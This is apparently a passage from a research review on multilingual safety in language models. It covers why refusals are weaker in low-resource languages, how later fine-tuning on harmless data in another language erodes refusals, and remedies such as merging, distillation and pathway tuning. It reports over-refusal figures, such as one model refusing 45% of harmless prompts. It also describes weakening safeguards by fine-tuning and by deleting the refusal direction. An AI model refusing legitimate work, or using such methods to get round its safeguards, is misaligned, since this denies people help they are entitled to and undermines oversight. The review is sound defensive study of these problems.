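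A moderately resourced African language in which a model of this size had received safety training would help separate the two problems, but Oppong and colleagues say that none exists. They also acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

### A shared direction that some languages barely trigger

Wang and colleagues used almost the same method and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They calculated refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity peaked around layer 12 in every language. They call the direction universal across "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model reliably refuses.

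The qualification in that phrase removes part of the conflict, since these models refuse most harmful requests in 13 of the 14 languages. Ivanova's results fall in between. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while those for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik diverged at the layer where Ivanova measured them.

The choice of prompts probably matters as well. Before averaging, Wang and colleagues dropped any harmful prompt if the model was less likely to open its answer with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", than with something else. Their directions therefore describe the model's internal state when it is about to refuse. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so their averages also include harmful prompts that the model was about to answer.

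That difference can produce both results from the same model. Suppose that one Hausa prompt in ten triggers the full English refusal signal and the other nine trigger none. Averaging over all ten prompts gives 10% of the English signal, while averaging over only the refused prompts, here just one, gives 100%. Unlike the averages, measurements for each prompt would show whether Hausa has a few strong signals or many faint ones.

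Overlap between harmful and harmless prompts is a further reason why a shared direction doesn't guarantee refusals. Both Wang and colleagues and Ivanova measured it with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is the average distance from its activations to those of its own group and b the average distance to those of the other group:

Silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when the two groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. This order is close to that of the compliance rates. In all three models that Wang and colleagues examined, English also had the best separation, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones.

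Separation only partly explains how often a model refuses harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, Yoruba had a higher separation score than German (0.317 versus 0.218), but the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster, which raises the score even when that cluster is close to the harmless one.

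Most likely, the model has one refusal mechanism for many languages, which a harmful request triggers only if the model first recognises the harm. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness coming first. In a language with little pretraining text, the model may recognise harm only weakly, at a different layer or not at all. This fits both the near-zero signals in Hausa and the parallel directions in Spanish and German. It doesn't fully explain Yoruba, whose direction was parallel to the English one in the smaller models but diverged from it in Qwen2.5-14B, although Ivanova used the same procedure.

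If the languages share one refusal mechanism, a later tuning stage that damages it in one language could weaken refusals in all of them. A stage that improves the model's Hausa could make the model safer, by helping it recognise harmful requests, or less safe, by making its answers to them more usable.

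## What later tuning in another language does to refusals

Ordinary instruction data in a new language usually contain no refusals, so tuning an instruct model on them doesn't penalise it for answering requests it used to decline. Refusals are also easy to disrupt. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier research that traces this weakness to the first few tokens of a reply. A model that opens with an apology will normally go on to refuse, and a little tuning can change how its replies open.

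Later tuning can weaken refusals even without a second language. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tuned the instruct versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 5,000 programming examples in three successive stages. Compliance with harmful English requests rose by 17.5 percentage points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call such losses a "critical failure mode", partly because most well-intentioned developers probably don't know about them.

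Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, found that learning a new language can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. A researcher has to compare this result with the same tuning in English to see how much the language itself contributes.

### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues made that comparison in a 2026 ICML study. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 English instruction pairs, starting from the older Dolly instruction set, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. The same model then translated the pairs into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The content is nearly the same in every language, so differences between the tuned models should come from the language or the quality of the translation.

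They tuned six small instruct models (Gemma-3 1B and 4B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen3 0.6B and 4B) with LoRA, using one of nine languages in each run. They ran every combination of model and language with three random seeds, for both one and three passes over the data, which makes 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 tuned models. The six untuned models and 27 runs at a gentler setting bring the total to 357.

Each model then received the 440 harmful requests of SORRY-Bench in English and, if it was tuned in another language, in that language too. The main results are averages over the seeds for the models trained for one pass over the data.

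### Tuning language by test language

The table describes how compliance with harmful requests changed in five of the six models.

| Instruct model | Tuned and tested in English | Tuned in another language, tested in English | Tuned and tested in that other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | More than doubled | Rose sharply, except after Irish | Rose sharply, except in Irish |
| Gemma-3-4B | Hardly changed | Mostly fell | Rose sharply, fourfold in Portuguese |
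| Llama-3.2-1B | Rose slightly | Rose after every language | Mixed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rose | Rose after every language | Rose only in Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Fell | Fell, except after Chinese | Fell, except in Chinese |

The sixth model, Qwen3-4B, generally refused more English requests after tuning. Changes were smaller in the larger models, but the larger model in a family didn't reliably behave like the smaller one.

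Gemma-3-4B is the most worrying case for a developer who tests only in English. After Portuguese tuning, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, but an English test would have shown nothing alarming. After Danish tuning, Llama-3.2-3B complied with more harmful requests in English but not in Danish, so a developer who tested only in Danish would miss the rise. Hawkins and colleagues therefore recommend running tuning experiments and safety tests in several languages. *BYOL* (2026), a project to add low-resource languages to existing models, reports that merging models helps preserve the original's behaviour on English-style tests of bias and toxicity, but its developers think merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

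Later tuning can reverse a model's response to an individual prompt. After English tuning, Llama-3.2-1B refused an English request about committing a murder in London three times out of three. After further tuning in Chinese, it answered the same request all three times.

The rise in English compliance after tuning in, say, Hindi is an example of damage spreading between languages. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, found that tuning on harmful examples in one language also weakens refusals in others. Harmless data had a less uniform effect in the Hawkins study, where English compliance mostly fell in Gemma-3-4B after tuning in other languages. Because the study tested each model only in English and its own tuning language, it doesn't show whether Portuguese tuning changes refusals in Spanish.

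### How hard the model trains

LoRA multiplies the term it adds to each layer's output by a fixed ratio, α/r, where r is the rank of the added matrices and α is a number the developer picks. In most runs, Hawkins and colleagues used a ratio of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00005, and they put the effective learning rate at about 0.0004 (8 × 0.00005). They chose this strong setting so that the models would adapt to a small dataset and any risks would show up. To check that it hadn't caused the drift, they repeated the runs for three models and three languages with a ratio of 2.

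The table gives compliance rates in percent.

| Model | Tuned in | English test: before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 | Test in tuning language: before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | | | |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | | | |
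| | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | | | |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

The English-tuned rows show that some of the damage to refusals does not depend on the new language. At the stronger setting, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in English rose by 35.3 points after English tuning, 41.8 after Portuguese and 46.6 after Hindi, so at least three quarters of the rise would have happened with English tuning alone. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose by 3.9 points after English tuning and by 15.0 to 16.0 after the other two, so most of that damage does seem to come from the language.

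Hawkins and colleagues conclude that all the models drifted significantly at the gentler setting. Most of their results support this, but Llama's English compliance only went from 34.5% to 35.0% after English tuning, a difference of about two requests out of 440. Which language looks riskier also depends on the strength of tuning. Portuguese tuning weakened Gemma's English refusals more than English tuning did at a ratio of 8, but less at a ratio of 2. Llama's compliance in Hindi rose slightly with gentle Hindi tuning and fell by nine points with strong tuning. The study therefore doesn't support ranking languages by risk.

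They also describe tuning in other languages as amplifying the effect of English tuning. In two thirds of cases, compliance in the tuning language rose by a larger factor than English compliance did after English tuning. Some of this amplification comes from lower starting rates, which turn the same rise in points into a larger factor. Small models usually start lower in other languages than in English, as Hawkins and colleagues point out. At the stronger setting, tuning Gemma-3-1B in Portuguese raised compliance by about 42 points in both test languages, which is a factor of 2.4 in English and 3.4 in Portuguese. In Hindi its compliance grew by a larger factor than with English tuning (2.5 against 2.2) but by fewer points (25.4 against 35.3).

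Longer training barely changed English compliance but often lowered compliance in the tuning language. In a few cases, Hawkins and colleagues tried five passes over the data, and compliance frequently dropped to zero. They take this as a sign that the models had stopped working properly.

They also tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the 8B and 14B Qwen models in English and Hindi at the gentler setting. The Qwen models again started with high compliance and refused more after tuning. Llama-3.1-8B complied more in English after both tunings, with a larger rise after English tuning. At the same strength, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance had risen more after Hindi tuning.

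Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers often pick training settings arbitrarily, and that safety results mean little unless the tuning is aimed at a specific capability goal. This general objection has some force here, because a developer would stop tuning once the model handled Portuguese well enough, and neither ratio was chosen to match that point. Results for a real Portuguese model might therefore fall anywhere between the two columns or outside them.

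### Whether ability explains the change

Hawkins and colleagues used TinyMMLU, a short version of the MMLU knowledge test, to check whether compliance changed only because the models got better or worse at answering. They found no consistent relationship between compliance and test scores. In Gemma-3-1B, higher scores went with higher compliance in English, and Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In Gemma-3-4B and both Qwen models, compliance generally fell while scores held steady or improved. They conclude that safety drift is largely independent of capability.

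Their test with ordinary requests supports this for Gemma-3-1B, which complied much more often with harmful requests and about as often as before with harmless ones. Llama-3.2-3B became more willing to answer harmful requests but less willing to answer harmless ones, so a general increase in helpfulness can't explain the change in either model.

The practical point for developers, that a stable knowledge score doesn't show whether refusals have held, seems sound. But "independent" is a strong word for the results in the tuning languages, because the knowledge test was in English and the ordinary requests appear to have been too. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that compliance in the tuning language may have risen because the models were getting better at that language. If so, compliance could rise without any loss of refusals, as it could with GPT-4 in Igbo.

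Another result fits that explanation. In tests in the tuning language, compliance rose more for languages in a higher resource class in Gemma-3-1B (rank correlation 0.70) and Llama-3.2-1B (0.84). One would expect this if brief tuning could produce fluent answers only in languages the models had seen enough of in pretraining. The other four models showed no significant correlation, and no model did when tested in English. These correlations are fragile because each model was tuned on only nine languages.

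Qwen3-0.6B probably became worse rather than safer. It answered 83.2% of the harmful English requests before any tuning, so it had few refusals to lose. After Hindi tuning at the stronger setting, it answered 36.5% of harmful requests in English and 4.8% in Hindi. It also answered fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was collapsing. But its knowledge score didn't fall, and its perplexity on English text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, improved slightly, as it did in the other models. The damage may therefore have been narrower than a general collapse, with the model keeping its knowledge but losing its ability to produce a proper reply.

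The Irish result is also easy to misread. Gemma-3-1B complied far more after tuning in every language except Irish, but this doesn't establish that Irish tuning is safe. Native speakers who reviewed 100 examples from each translated tuning set judged 17% of the Irish ones inaccurate, and no more than 2% in any other language. Irish tuning also changed the models' perplexity on Irish text much more than tuning in the other languages changed perplexity on text in those languages. Perplexity on Irish text fell in the Gemma and Qwen models and rose in the Llama ones.

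The scoring was less reliable in Irish as well. When reviewers checked the English translations of the models' answers, they found them only 74% accurate for Irish and Tagalog, compared with 91% to 99% for the other languages. Any of these problems could lower the measured compliance.

Hindi had a milder version of the same problem. A reviewer noticed that the first translation left many English words in the text, so Hawkins and colleagues rewrote the instruction for Hindi alone, asking for everyday vocabulary and no Latin script. The other languages got a one-line instruction. Hindi's large effects may therefore be partly due to its translation, which removed English more thoroughly than the others.

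### What moved inside the models

Hawkins and colleagues offer an explanation based on representation drift. At a given layer they calculate an English refusal direction, v, before and after tuning, and take the difference:

Δv = v(after tuning) − v(before tuning)

They used 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts and a layer 80% of the way through each model. To compare tuned models, they used principal component analysis to reduce the Δv vectors to the two dimensions along which the vectors differ most. These dimensions preserve 65% to 78% of the variation. Each point's distance from the origin measures how far tuning moved the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

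English tuning moved five of the six models more than tuning in any other language did, yet it often changed their compliance rates the least. Whether compliance rose or fell depended on the model. The Llama models that moved least showed the largest rises in compliance. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B refused more when they moved a little and returned to their original rate when they moved a lot. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a small shift leaves a model uncertain about a request, so it falls back on its design's default, which is to answer for Llama and to refuse for the larger Gemma and Qwen models.

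The account is clever but has little support. It doesn't fit Gemma-3-1B or Qwen3-0.6B, where distance and compliance had no consistent relationship. Nobody measured the uncertainty it relies on. Each model has only nine data points, one per tuning language, and the English one is often far from the rest and near the original compliance rate, so it alone could produce much of the trend. The analysis also used only English prompts, so it can't explain the fourfold rise in Gemma-3-4B's compliance in Portuguese.

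It is also hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and colleagues' explanation for lost English ability, in which more drift means more damage. Here the largest drift often came with the least change in refusals. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, two kinds of tuning turned Mistral's refusal direction about equally far. After tuning on harmless examples alone, the direction's cosine with the original was 0.74, and the model complied with 70% of harmful requests. When the data also included refusals, the cosine was 0.72, but the model complied with only 1%. The distance activations move seems to be a poor predictor of whether a model still refuses.

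### Whether order is the cause

The makers of all the models in the Hawkins study had already tuned them, including on refusals, before Hawkins and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 harmless pairs in one language. No run mixed the nine languages, and none mixed the harmless pairs with the makers' original data. Training on the pairs and the original data together might have preserved refusals, because the refusal examples would have countered updates that weakened them. It might also have weakened refusals, if the many examples of answering had outweighed the examples of refusing. Without such a run, the results can't show that training in stages caused the drift.

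As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained models on the same multilingual data in different language orders and measured refusals in each language. In the closest work, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado varied the order of tasks. They tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on 5,000 examples each of programming, German news summarisation and science questions, in all six possible orders. After each stage they tested the models on 240 harmful English requests from the HarmBench set.

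Compliance ended above its starting rate in every order, but by very different amounts. The table gives final compliance in percent, averaged over the two orders that end with each task.

| Last stage | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before tuning) | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Programming | 62.5 | 22.1 |
| German summarisation | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Science questions | 75.4 | 47.7 |

In Llama, the rates for individual orders ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Three random seeds for one of the orders gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so the range can't be noise. In Gemma-2-9B, a model with stronger refusals, the rate rose from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%, depending on the order.

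The effect of the German stage depended heavily on its position. When it came first, Llama's compliance rose from 5.8% to 28.7%. When it came second, compliance rose by 11.7 points if science questions had come before it, but did not rise if programming had. When it came last, compliance fell by 0.8 points in one order and rose by 5.8 in the other. Measuring only one position could therefore lead a developer to conclude that German data are dangerous or that they are nearly harmless. Part of the reason may be that the first harmless stage, whatever its content, removes most of the refusals that are easily lost.

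This is good evidence that order matters for refusals in staged tuning, but much weaker evidence about the order of languages. German appears only in the summarisation task, so the effects of language and task can't be separated. German is also a high-resource language, and all the safety tests were in English. The experiment included no joint run on the three tasks, so it doesn't show whether any sequence is worse than a mixture.

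Studies of the order of safety training point the same way. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found that safety declined more when tuning for a skill came after safety tuning than before it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a more strictly controlled experiment late in pretraining. All the models saw the same safety text and the same web text, in one order or the other, and then went through preference training. The loss of refusals on three tests of harmful requests averaged 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 when the safety text came last, and 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 when it came first. Because the models saw the same text, the difference must come from the order.

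Both results concern safety data and other data, and neither involves language. They suggest a mechanism that would also apply when an instruct model is later tuned in a new language, because its refusals always come from the earlier stage.

*Language Exposure Matters* comes closest among studies of language order, because it varies that order in pretraining and compares matched mixtures. For instance, with 80% English and 10% each of Dutch and Chinese, models that saw the languages mixed scored 46.59 in Dutch and 44.42 in Chinese, while models that began with English alone scored 40.81 and 40.19. The models are small and the scores measure ability rather than refusals, so the results show only that such a matched comparison is feasible.

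Hawkins and colleagues have published the 1,000 examples and the harmful requests in all nine languages, which is most of what such a comparison would need for refusals. A researcher could tune some copies of one instruct model on all 9,000 pairs together and others on one language after another in several orders, for the same number of updates, and test every copy in every language. That would isolate the effect of the order of the new languages. Testing the order of refusals and new languages would also require safety data that the researcher controls, so that some copies of a base model could train on refusals and multilingual answers in a single run and others on the refusals first.

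## Adding safety examples in other languages

If tuning on harmless data in a new language can weaken an instruct model's refusals, developers can add refusal examples to the first stage, every stage or a final stage. A developer who starts from a published instruct model has in effect already included them in the first stage, without extra work, but every later stage can overwrite them. Mixing some into every stage keeps refusals in the loss throughout, but each stage then needs safety data in its own languages. No later training can overwrite a final stage of safety examples, but that stage can reduce the model's abilities or cause over-refusal.

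### Safety first or ability first

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* describes a 2024 experiment in which a group at Meta tuned the base version of Llama-2 7B on a safety task and an ability task, one after the other. They ran each pair in both orders, with three random seeds. Each task had a little over 2,200 examples. Among the safety tasks, ToxiGenQA has the model judge whether a statement about a minority is toxic, BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to detect stereotyping, and SaFeRDialogues trains the model to reply gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark. The ability tasks are ARC (school science) and two sets of common-sense questions, CQA and CQA2.

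The table shows forgetting, the percentage-point drop in accuracy on the first task during the second stage. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Safety task | Safety lost to later ARC | to later CQA | to later CQA2 | ARC lost to later safety | CQA lost | CQA2 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 6.87 | 3.98 | 38.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 9.29 |
| BBQ | 43.45 | 46.85 | 13.52 | 1.02 | 16.87 | 7.37 |
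| SaFeRDialogues | 3.21 | 0.84 | 4.36 | 0.38 | −0.03 | −1.00 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, 17.9 points on average against 3.8 for the ability tasks. This favours training on safety last, but the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It also provides little evidence about refusals, because ToxiGenQA and BBQ test whether a model picks the right label. SaFeRDialogues, the only task in which the model writes its own reply, lost the least.

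The group also measured whether the loss fell harder on some people than on others:

Biased forgetting for a group = forgetting for that group − forgetting overall

The largest value was 10.09, when ToxiGenQA was followed by CQA2. Accuracy fell by 38 points overall and by about 48 on statements about Muslims. These groups are demographic, so the value doesn't measure how unevenly refusals fade across languages. The same formula would work for languages if each had its own column in the score matrix.

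Their explanation is that safety tasks settle in a more delicate spot. If the second stage moves the weights by Δθ, then approximately:

Rise in the first task's loss ≤ ½ × ρ × |Δθ|²

Here ρ is the steepest curvature of the loss where the first stage ended. It was much higher for ToxiGenQA and BBQ than for the ability tasks. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, although the fit used only six tasks.

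A third stage with 5% of the safety data, about 110 examples, nearly restored the original accuracy and only slightly reduced performance on the ability task. Five updates on the full safety set had a similar effect, so the model had probably not lost the skill altogether. A short final safety stage may therefore be enough if the model has already learned the same material.

Newer evidence supports adding safety data early. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds it between pretraining and instruction tuning in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and reports that the gains last even when later tuning uses only general data.

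### Mixing safety data or merging models

*DataRx* (2026) reports "highly inconsistent results" from adding random safety examples to a later stage of tuning for a specific task, and concludes that the choice of examples matters more than whether to add any.

Merging separately tuned copies of a model, as Owodunni and Kumar did with languages, avoids the question of order. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared merging with training on mixed data in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had no particular safety tuning. Their mixture had about one safety example for every five general ones. For the merged models, they tuned one copy on general data and another on safety data. The simplest of their four merging methods takes a weighted average of the two models. SLERP moves between them along an arc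 instead of a straight line. TIES keeps only the larger changes to the weights and averages those that agree with the majority direction, and DARE-TIES first discards some changes at random. The researchers applied all four methods after supervised tuning and again after preference training. GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the change in harmful answers relative to Aya 23 and the share of ordinary requests on which the tuned model beat Aya 23.

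| Method | Supervised: harmful answers (%) | Supervised: wins (%) | Preference: harmful answers (%) | Preference: wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4 | 70.0 | −39.2 | 70.7 |
| Safety data only | −64.4 | 64.8 | −68.2 | 75.0 |
| Mixture | −56.6 | 67.4 | −54.7 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average | −49.1 | 76.0 | −48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP | −58.2 | 72.6 | −57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES | −45.2 | 74.9 | −65.1 | 63.6 |
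| DARE-TIES | −56.1 | 70.0 | −55.9 | 78.5 |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging models beats mixing training data, by up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety. The two figures come from different merged models, and the one with the 10% safety gain did worse than the mixture on ordinary requests. Only SLERP beat the mixture on both measures in both settings. After supervised tuning, the merged models gave 4.6% more harmful answers than the mixture on average. General data alone had already removed about 40% of the harmful answers, so the safety examples account for only part of any of these results.

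In English, the mixture was safer than every merged model in both settings. In Hindi, however, SLERP cut harmful answers by 65.1% after supervised tuning, compared with 47.3% for the mixture. Most of SLERP's small overall lead after supervised tuning comes from Hindi, so merging seems to have made safety more even across languages without improving it much overall.

Aakanksha and colleagues also tuned one model per language, each with the same share of safety data, and merged the six with TIES. The merged model gave up to 6.6% fewer harmful answers than the model tuned on the multilingual mixture, and its win rate was 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked even better, which suggests the languages interfere with one another.

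Preference training reduced harmful answers by 61.2% when done after a SLERP merge and by 57.8% when done before it, but wins were four points lower when it was done after the merge. It also isn't a dependable last step in every language, since it undid part of the earlier gain when Shen and colleagues applied it to ten languages together.

### How many languages the safety data need

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, varied the languages of the safety data. They used versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests because other developers had deleted the refusal direction. They then used preference training, with 2,889 pairs in each language, to teach the models to choose a refusal over a harmful answer. The table gives average compliance rates in Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

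| Safety data | Pairs | Llama 8B (%) | Llama 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.99 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.29 | 9.06 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 3.85 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.89 | 2.86 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 5.98 | 0.77 |

English pairs alone restored most refusals in six languages that the safety data left out. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English isn't sufficient. This holds for the larger model, where compliance stayed at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. In the smaller 8B model, the paper's figures show that English alone did better than all twelve languages, although its text says the twelve-language data was best for both models.

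Recovering refusals may also be easier than learning them. Deleting the refusal direction probably leaves much of a model's ability to recognise harm intact, so the training may only have reconnected that ability to refusal. These six languages have far more text available than Hausa or Twi, although the paper calls all six low-resource.

### Distilling another model's refusals

In distillation, a smaller student model trains on the answers of a stronger teacher. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune three instruct models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 prompts in ten languages. They tested the students on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of these.

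| Student: compliance rate (%) | Before | All teacher answers | Plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on a safer model's answers made Gemma and Qwen less safe, and repeated runs confirmed both results. Llama's apparent drop in safety was noise, since its four runs average 12.4% (the paper prints a mean of 12.73%), slightly below the starting rate. Full fine-tuning of Gemma gave much the same result as LoRA, and lower learning rates brought no overall improvement.

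Zhang and colleagues propose three causes: the student model forgets its earlier safety training, it amplifies the teacher's weaknesses, and it learns from the teacher's "boundary" answers. Boundary answers engage carefully with a sensitive subject without being unsafe, such as a long discussion of whether Hitler had any good ideas. The student may learn to engage with such subjects without learning to be careful. Another model classified 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary cases and 57.2% as plain refusals.

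Training only on plain refusals reversed the damage in Llama and Qwen and reduced it in Gemma. But this filter also removed the remaining 9.7% of answers, a category that includes nonsense and outright compliance with harmful requests, so the improvement can't be credited to removing boundary answers alone. The study also didn't measure over-refusal, and a student trained only on refusals could lower its compliance rate by refusing more requests of every kind. Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 70.4% to 61.5% with the filtered data.

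Results were mixed in Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data. After training on all the teacher's answers, Llama gave about 3% fewer unsafe answers in both languages. Qwen's answers became more coherent and more of them were unsafe, so a safety stage can also make a model more useful to someone with a harmful request.

Self-distillation, which uses a model's own safeguards in high-resource languages to train it in others, may do better. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained on four of the ten languages it tested and reports stable safety gains in the other six, including Swahili and Javanese.

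### Tuning the pathways that languages share

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, chose which weights the safety examples could change. For each language, they scored every neuron in a model's feed-forward layers by how much it contributed to refusing 802 harmful prompts. They kept the top 3% in each layer and dropped any neuron that also ranked highly for 1,000 ordinary prompts.

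They then looked for two kinds of links between the remaining neurons in adjacent layers. The first kind joins neurons that are active together more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. To find the second kind, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average on ordinary prompts and checked whether neurons in the next layer changed more than they did after the same intervention on random neurons. The linked neurons form that language's safety pathway, and the part that overlaps with the English pathway is the shared pathway.

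Disabling the shared pathway raised Qwen3-8B's compliance on translated harmful prompts from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling a random set of the same size changed almost nothing. This is causal evidence, unlike Oppong and colleagues' measurements of refusal directions.

Miao and colleagues translated harmful requests and their refusals from English for training, and updated only the weights in the English pathway, which make up between 0.46% and 0.71% of the model. As in ordinary joint tuning, the English examples help another language if the two languages' gradients point in the same direction, but here only the gradients within the shared pathway matter.

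Across English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili, the pathway method reduced compliance on MultiJail from 12.3% to 2.3% in Gemma-2-9B and from 34.9% to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary supervised tuning left Llama at 25.0%. The pathway method's advantage over LoRA is less consistent. In a comparison over twelve languages, the two tied in Gemma at 2.5% and were close in Llama, at 5.9% for LoRA and 5.0% for the pathway method. The gap was large only in Qwen, at 24.9% for LoRA and 8.3% for the pathway method. The Qwen figures need checking, because the rate before tuning is 15.2% in one comparison and 28.1% in another that covers two more languages, yet the rate after tuning is 8.29% in both.

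English safety data alone brought Gemma's compliance on MultiJail down to 3.9% but left Qwen's at 23.4%. To test transfer, Miao and colleagues removed one language at a time from Gemma's safety data and tested the model in that language. Average compliance across Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

### Refusing too much

Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After pathway tuning, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. They describe the rates as comparable to the original models'. Qwen's increase is small in absolute terms, from about 4 to 14 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but its refusal rate more than tripled. XSTest is in English, so it wouldn't detect over-refusal that tuning caused in Bengali.

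In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested whether models refuse harmful prompts and answer similar harmless ones across languages. They replaced the harmful words in English prompts with labelled slots, translated the resulting templates, and filled the slots with harmful or harmless terms to produce matched pairs in up to 60 languages. On the set covering 44 languages, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 0.5% of the translated harmful prompts but refused 45.1% of the harmless ones. The next version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, a Swiss open model, answered 2.8% of harmful prompts, down from 10.5%, but refused 29.6% of harmless ones, up from 12.2%. These over-refusal rates are probably overestimates, because human reviewers agreed that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

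Neuwinger and colleagues also built training data this way, expanding 2,500 English prompts into more than a million in 44 languages. They report that training on this data improved resistance to harmful requests and reduced over-refusal, which suggests that safety data should also include matched harmless examples.

### What each remedy needed

| Remedy | Languages in the safety data | Safety examples | Result in left-out languages |
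|---|---|---|---|
| Merging (Aakanksha and colleagues) | 6 | About 15% of the mixture | Not tested |
| Preference training (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | 1 to 12 | 2,889 pairs per language | Large gains from English alone, weaker in the 70B model |
| Distillation (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 | 28,190, or 16,115 after filtering | Llama slightly safer, Qwen less safe |
| Pathway tuning (Miao and colleagues) | 10 | Not stated | Gains in all five languages tested, in Gemma |

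The smallest safety set in these studies has 2,889 pairs. A few dozen examples were enough to spread ordinary instruction-following across languages in PaLM 2, but none of these studies tested so few refusals per language.

There is also little evidence for the languages where the need is greatest. The least-resourced languages in the table's four studies are Bengali, Nepali, Swahili and Javanese, and none of the studies reports results in Hausa, Igbo or Twi. Pathway tuning depends on a language already sharing part of the English pathway, but Oppong and colleagues found almost no English refusal signal in Hausa, Twi or Amharic prompts. Miao and colleagues suggest that languages with little pretraining text, such as Nepali, may depend more on safety examples of their own. Their two automatic judges agreed on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones, so a compliance rate of a few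 percent in Swahili is hard to interpret.

A developer could also filter the model's conversations instead of changing its refusals. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes work in which translating text and then classifying it beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Later tuning of the main model can't overwrite a separate filter, although the filter's accuracy depends on the quality of the translation.

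None of the four studies followed its safety training with ordinary tuning in another language and then measured refusals again. None compared putting the same multilingual safety data in the first stage, in every stage, and in the last stage, so the evidence in the dispute over placement still comes from English experiments and from merging.
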